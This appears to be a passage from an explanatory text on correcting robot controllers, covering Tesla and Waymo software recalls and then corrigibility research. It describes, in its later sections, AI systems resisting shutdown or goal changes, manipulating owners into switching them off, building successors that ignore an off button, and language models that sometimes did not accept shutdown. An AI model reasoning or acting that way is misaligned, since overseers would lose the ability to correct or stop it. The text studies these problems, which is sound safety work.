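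A few real runs can correct an estimate from a simulator that overestimates success. Suppose the corrected arm succeeds in 94 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, and the engineer repeats 50 of those starts on the real arm. The simulated arm succeeded in 46 of the 50, and the real arm succeeds in all but six of those 46 and in none of the other four. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 12 percentage points on these starts, and subtracting that from 94 gives an estimate of 82 per cent for the real arm. This is about as precise as an estimate from 75 real runs. If the two arms had disagreed on ten starts, with only the simulated arm succeeding on eight and only the real arm on two, the combined estimate would have been less precise than one from the 50 real runs alone.

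### Tesla's rolling stop

Two recalls of self-driving software show how companies have reported corrections to robots already on the road. In October 2020, Tesla sent an update with a "rolling stop" function to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping if seven conditions held, including that the driver had enabled the function and the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The cars were doing what Tesla had designed them to do, so the fault was in the intended behaviour.

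In January 2022, after two meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla decided to disable the function in a recall of 53,822 cars. Tesla's report doesn't describe any test of the change or explain how the company had built the function. The seven conditions read like hand-written rules, but the record doesn't show whether engineers changed code, a trained model or both.

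It is also unclear whether the fault came back. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which covers 362,758 cars, lists four problems, including "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs. Fortune (2023) reported that the recall notice gave failing to stop completely as an example. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and reported no cause. A network trained on human driving could learn to cut stops short without any rolling-stop function, but neither report shows that this happened.

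### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then set off again before the lights went out. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, a behaviour that Waymo could not simply switch off. The problem began with a release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated the car as being in a bus's way and moved it on. This version could have passed an acceptance test that checked only whether the car stopped for a bus.

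Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It installed the change on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo reports "successful validation" before the installation but does not describe the method. The same release contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so nobody could attribute a later improvement to the main fix alone. Waymo refers only to "software changes", so, as with Tesla, the record does not show whether engineers rewrote code, retrained a model or did both.

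The school district in Austin, Texas, could check independently whether Waymo's software updates had worked, because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code § 12-1-73* (2025), the district's letter to Waymo of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which that delay cannot explain.

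The cars continued to pass stopped buses after the fix. It is harder to tell whether they did so less often. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without any would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so a shorter period without violations would have been little evidence of improvement. Between 1 December and 12 January there were four violations in roughly four school weeks, compared with six expected at the old rate. Even with no improvement, there would be four or fewer 29 per cent of the time.

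The violation of 12 January also had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A test that supplied the driving software with correct answers would have missed this failure, so an acceptance test should cover the whole system, including the people who advise it.

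In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny (2026) notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*. The rate could still have fallen, because the period after the fix lasted almost a year, while the period between the faulty release and the fix lasted less than three months. To compare the rates, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who gave only a general figure of thousands of encounters a week.

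Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, the improvement is probably real, because at Austin's old rate there would have been about fifteen violations in ten school weeks. But the lack of citations would not show which of Waymo's changes caused the improvement, and a car can break the law without getting a citation. NHTSA's query was still open on 20 November 2026, when Waymo announced two further recalls, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

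When a fix is hard to verify, a company can also keep its robots out of the situations that cause the fault. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses pick up and drop off children. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). A year later, after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide while it worked on the closed-lane fault.

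### What a programmed controller adds

If Tesla's rolling stop was ordinary code, an engineer could check its removal more thoroughly than any road test could. Its seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 combinations, and a unit test (a short program that runs one part of the code on chosen inputs and checks the result) can try them all. Exactly one combination should let the car roll through before the recall, and none should afterwards. Another program can list every line that differs between the two releases, and a colleague can review those lines before the update goes out.

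Comparing two trained networks in this way is rarely useful. Fine-tuning can slightly change billions of weights, and a reviewer can't tell from a list of those changes where the robot will put the cups.

Unit tests can miss faults too, because each covers only the part it runs. A test that the kitchen arm's `cup_target` equals SINK would pass even if the planner dropped every cup ten centimetres short of the sink, because that fault is in λ. Likewise, a test that supplies the message "no pedestrians" can't reveal that the camera has missed a pedestrian.

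Reviewers who compare two releases line by line can miss faults in code that nobody changed. At Waymo, the features that moved cars out of the way were older than the faulty release, and a change in how the software predicted other road users triggered them. Even if all of this code was hand-written, the comparison might have shown nothing new in the part that set the car moving. Programmers would have to run both releases through the same encounters with school buses, and a rare fault would take as many runs to find as it does in a neural network.

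## Whether a controller would resist being corrected

The kitchen arm does nothing to help or hinder an engineer who retrains it, edits its weights or tests the result. Its goal may be hard to find and change, but only because of how training stored it. If the retrained arm goes back to the stove in a situation its corrections did not cover, it is not resisting. A system that acted to keep its goal would pose a different difficulty. A planner might act to stop anyone from editing its goal even if that goal is a single editable line, and a tangled network can be almost impossible to correct without ever acting to protect its goal.

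### Why a planner might protect its goal

The best-known argument that a system would protect its goal comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. A transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess-playing robot as its example. The argument has four steps:

1. The system chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve its goal.
2. A change to its goal would affect everything it does afterwards.
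3. Judged by the present goal, a future spent pursuing another goal scores badly.
4. The system therefore ranks actions that prevent the change above actions that allow it, unless prevention costs too much.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. A chess robot needs no survival instinct to resist being turned off, because it can't win any more games once it is off. In Omohundro's view, this resistance depends on whether the system can predict the effects of its actions and reason about them, not on whether it is a neural network or a hand-written program.

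Suppose the kitchen arm is a planner that scores one point for every cup it puts on the stove and handles ten cups a day. Tonight its owner will change the target to the sink. If the arm plans only for the cup in its gripper, that cup is worth one point whatever happens tonight, so the arm has no reason to interfere. If it plans for 30 days, it predicts 10 points if it allows the change and 300 if it prevents it. Preventing the change is then worthwhile as long as doing so loses fewer than 290 points. But if the arm's 30-day predictions assume that its program will never change, it predicts 300 points whether or not it interferes, and again has no reason to.

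The argument that a controller would resist correction assumes that the system foresees the modification, has aims that extend beyond the current task, and judges the future by its present goal. It also assumes that the system can act in a way that would affect the outcome. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system that gains by publicly committing to a new goal to deter an opponent.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replies that the drives are less threatening when a system can't be confident of winning a conflict, because it then has to compare the expected value of conflict with that of cooperation. If the arm had a 2 per cent chance of preventing the change, and its owner would switch it off immediately if it failed, trying would be worth 0.02 × 300, or 6 points, compared with 10 for accepting the change.

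### Present robot controllers

VLAs such as π0.5 do not appear to meet these conditions. π0.5 learns only to reproduce a demonstrator's next movements, and on the robot it produces each chunk of movement without comparing possible futures. Nothing in its usual inputs indicates that an engineer plans to retrain it. The value function that Physical Intelligence uses in RECAP predicts outcomes only up to the end of the current run. World-action models predict how a scene such as a table top will change, not whether the model will later be fine-tuned. This conclusion is based on how people build and train these controllers, not on an experiment testing whether they resist.

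A robot that uses a VLA to control its movements may still get its plans from a language model, which can read about a coming shutdown and reason about it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that seven language models working on software tasks mostly stopped when told to, although none did so every time. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes did not accept shutdown, and that explicit instructions made this less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it.

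The cause is disputed. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed earlier results from Palisade to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation, according to a project write-up published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Biyani's group gave the models their goals in the prompt, so its results don't show how a model would behave if training had given it an unintended goal. Both tests were about shutdown, not retraining.

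### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system at least tolerates their attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or reports the damage, and any new system it builds is corrigible too. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple machine stop at the press of a button, and that the problem arises only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider interfering.

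"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies the shutdown button as a small model of correction in general. In the simplest design, a controller earns points for normal work until somebody presses the button, and then earns a fixed reward for shutting down safely. Suppose a robot arm expects 50 points from a normal day. If shutting down earns 10, the arm loses 40 points when the button is pressed, so it has reason to prevent a press. If shutting down earns 90, it has reason to provoke one, perhaps by misbehaving. A reward of exactly 50 removes both incentives, but only until the arm's expected score for the day changes.

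Utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, adjusts the reward automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the planner maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here a is the action the planner takes before it observes whether the button is pressed, and E is an expected value. If normal work is worth 50 and shutting down 10, f is 40, so the expected score is 50 whether or not the button is pressed. If half the cups disappear and normal work is worth only 25, f falls to 15 and the expected score is 25 in both cases. Because f does not depend on what the arm does after a press, the arm's best response to a press is still to shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that such a planner will not give up any normal score just to make a press more or less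 likely.

The same proof exposes a fault, which is that the planner will not pay anything to keep the button working either. Suppose the arm writes the control program for a second arm and can choose between two versions:

| | Normal work | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second arm ignores the button | 50 | −1,000 | 1,050 | 50 |
| Second arm obeys the button | 49.9 | 10 | 39.9 | 49.9 |

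The planner picks the version that ignores the button because it scores 0.1 points higher. The term f cancels any penalty that U_S gives this choice, however large.

Soares and colleagues also found that the formula rewards "managing the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The system can also build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the device in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The formula gives a press the same value, so building the device is worth 10 and the system builds it. A kitchen arm with this formula would have reason to get its owner to switch it off whenever things were going badly.

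Soares and colleagues think this second fault might be fixed by having the planner work out what would have happened without a press, instead of considering only the cases in which no press occurred. They expect preserving the button to be harder, because a planner that behaves exactly like a normal one until the press can't also spend effort on keeping the button in order. Writing U_S is also difficult, because a machine that stops instantly may endanger the people around it. For example, an arm holding a pan of hot oil should put it down before switching off.

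*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that such a system would shut down rather than harm people if it escaped their control. Soares and colleagues had already objected that a system with this goal has reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it seems.

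*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a standard by Carey and Everitt, called shutdown instructability, that requires more than obeying the shutdown button. The system must make sure that it receives a shutdown command whenever carrying on would do more harm than good on average, and shutting down must never be harmful. A system that stops when told to would still fail if it had misled its owner about whether to stop it.

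### The off-switch game

A robot that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to prevent it, but no reason to welcome it either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores how a robot could have a reason to welcome it. The robot in the paper aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off gives it information about what is best. Robots that learn reward weights from a person's pushes similarly treat corrections as evidence.

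The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the arm believes that putting a certain cup on the stove is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an owner who knows the true value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

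Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because the owner allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the action is worth. If it is sure that the action is worth +10 but expects the owner to stop it by mistake 10 per cent of the time, acting is worth 10 and deferring only 9. An uncertain robot can tolerate many more mistakes. If the owner wrongly stops good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate e, deferring in the first example is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. At a 10 per cent error rate that is 4.6, and deferring remains the best option until the owner is wrong about 43 per cent of the time.

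A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. Making a robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies does less useful work. In their simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

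Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the result depends on the programmers describing the robot's uncertainty correctly. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model behind the off-switch game. If cups on the stove were good under every possible preference the programmers gave the arm, it would treat the owner's attempt to stop it as a mistake, even if it was uncertain about many other things. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and learn the answer from people, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

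Carey therefore favours systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Hadfield-Menell's group acknowledges another limit of their game, in which the robot can learn the action's value only from the person. If it had other sources, it might do better to consult them and bypass her.

### Interruptions that distort learning

A robot that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid being stopped without any foresight. If interrupted runs earn less reward, training will steer it away from situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down outside and carry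 it in, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins with how the program represents an interruption. Instead of treating it as part of the world, like the rain, they treat it as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice of action. Whether this removes the bias depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

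Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot makes a single trip, where stepping outside earns no reward, carrying in the box is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning's target for stepping outside is 0.9 in any weather, because Q-learning always uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, or 0.45 on average. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out for the boxes and the Sarsa robot stays in to sort.

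Sarsa needs only a small change. When the operator forces an action, the program updates the estimate with an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen. Deleting the interrupted runs instead can also bias learning. If an operator stops only the trips that are going badly, the remaining trips make going outside look better than it is.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classifies Q-learning's behaviour as a kind of ignorance. A robot using Q-learning learns as if it will always act optimally in future, so it effectively disregards the possibility that somebody will change its policy. The review describes this as equivalent, in a certain sense, to indifference.

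The guarantees for both learning rules hold only if the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often and can get from any situation to any other, which is impossible once it has broken a cup. The operator's interruptions must also leave it enough chances to explore early on. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a controller directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimates.

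They also assume that the reward is correct, so safe interruptibility protects the goal a robot is learning, whether or not it is the right one. If the cup arm learned by Q-learning from a reward for cups on the stove, it would still learn to go to the stove even if its owner stopped it on most trips, as long as it completed enough of the others. In learning from interventions, by contrast, the arm learns from the timing of her takeover that its approach was wrong. An engineer therefore has to distinguish stops that should change what the robot learns, such as one on the way to the stove, from stops that should not, such as one to let a child walk past.
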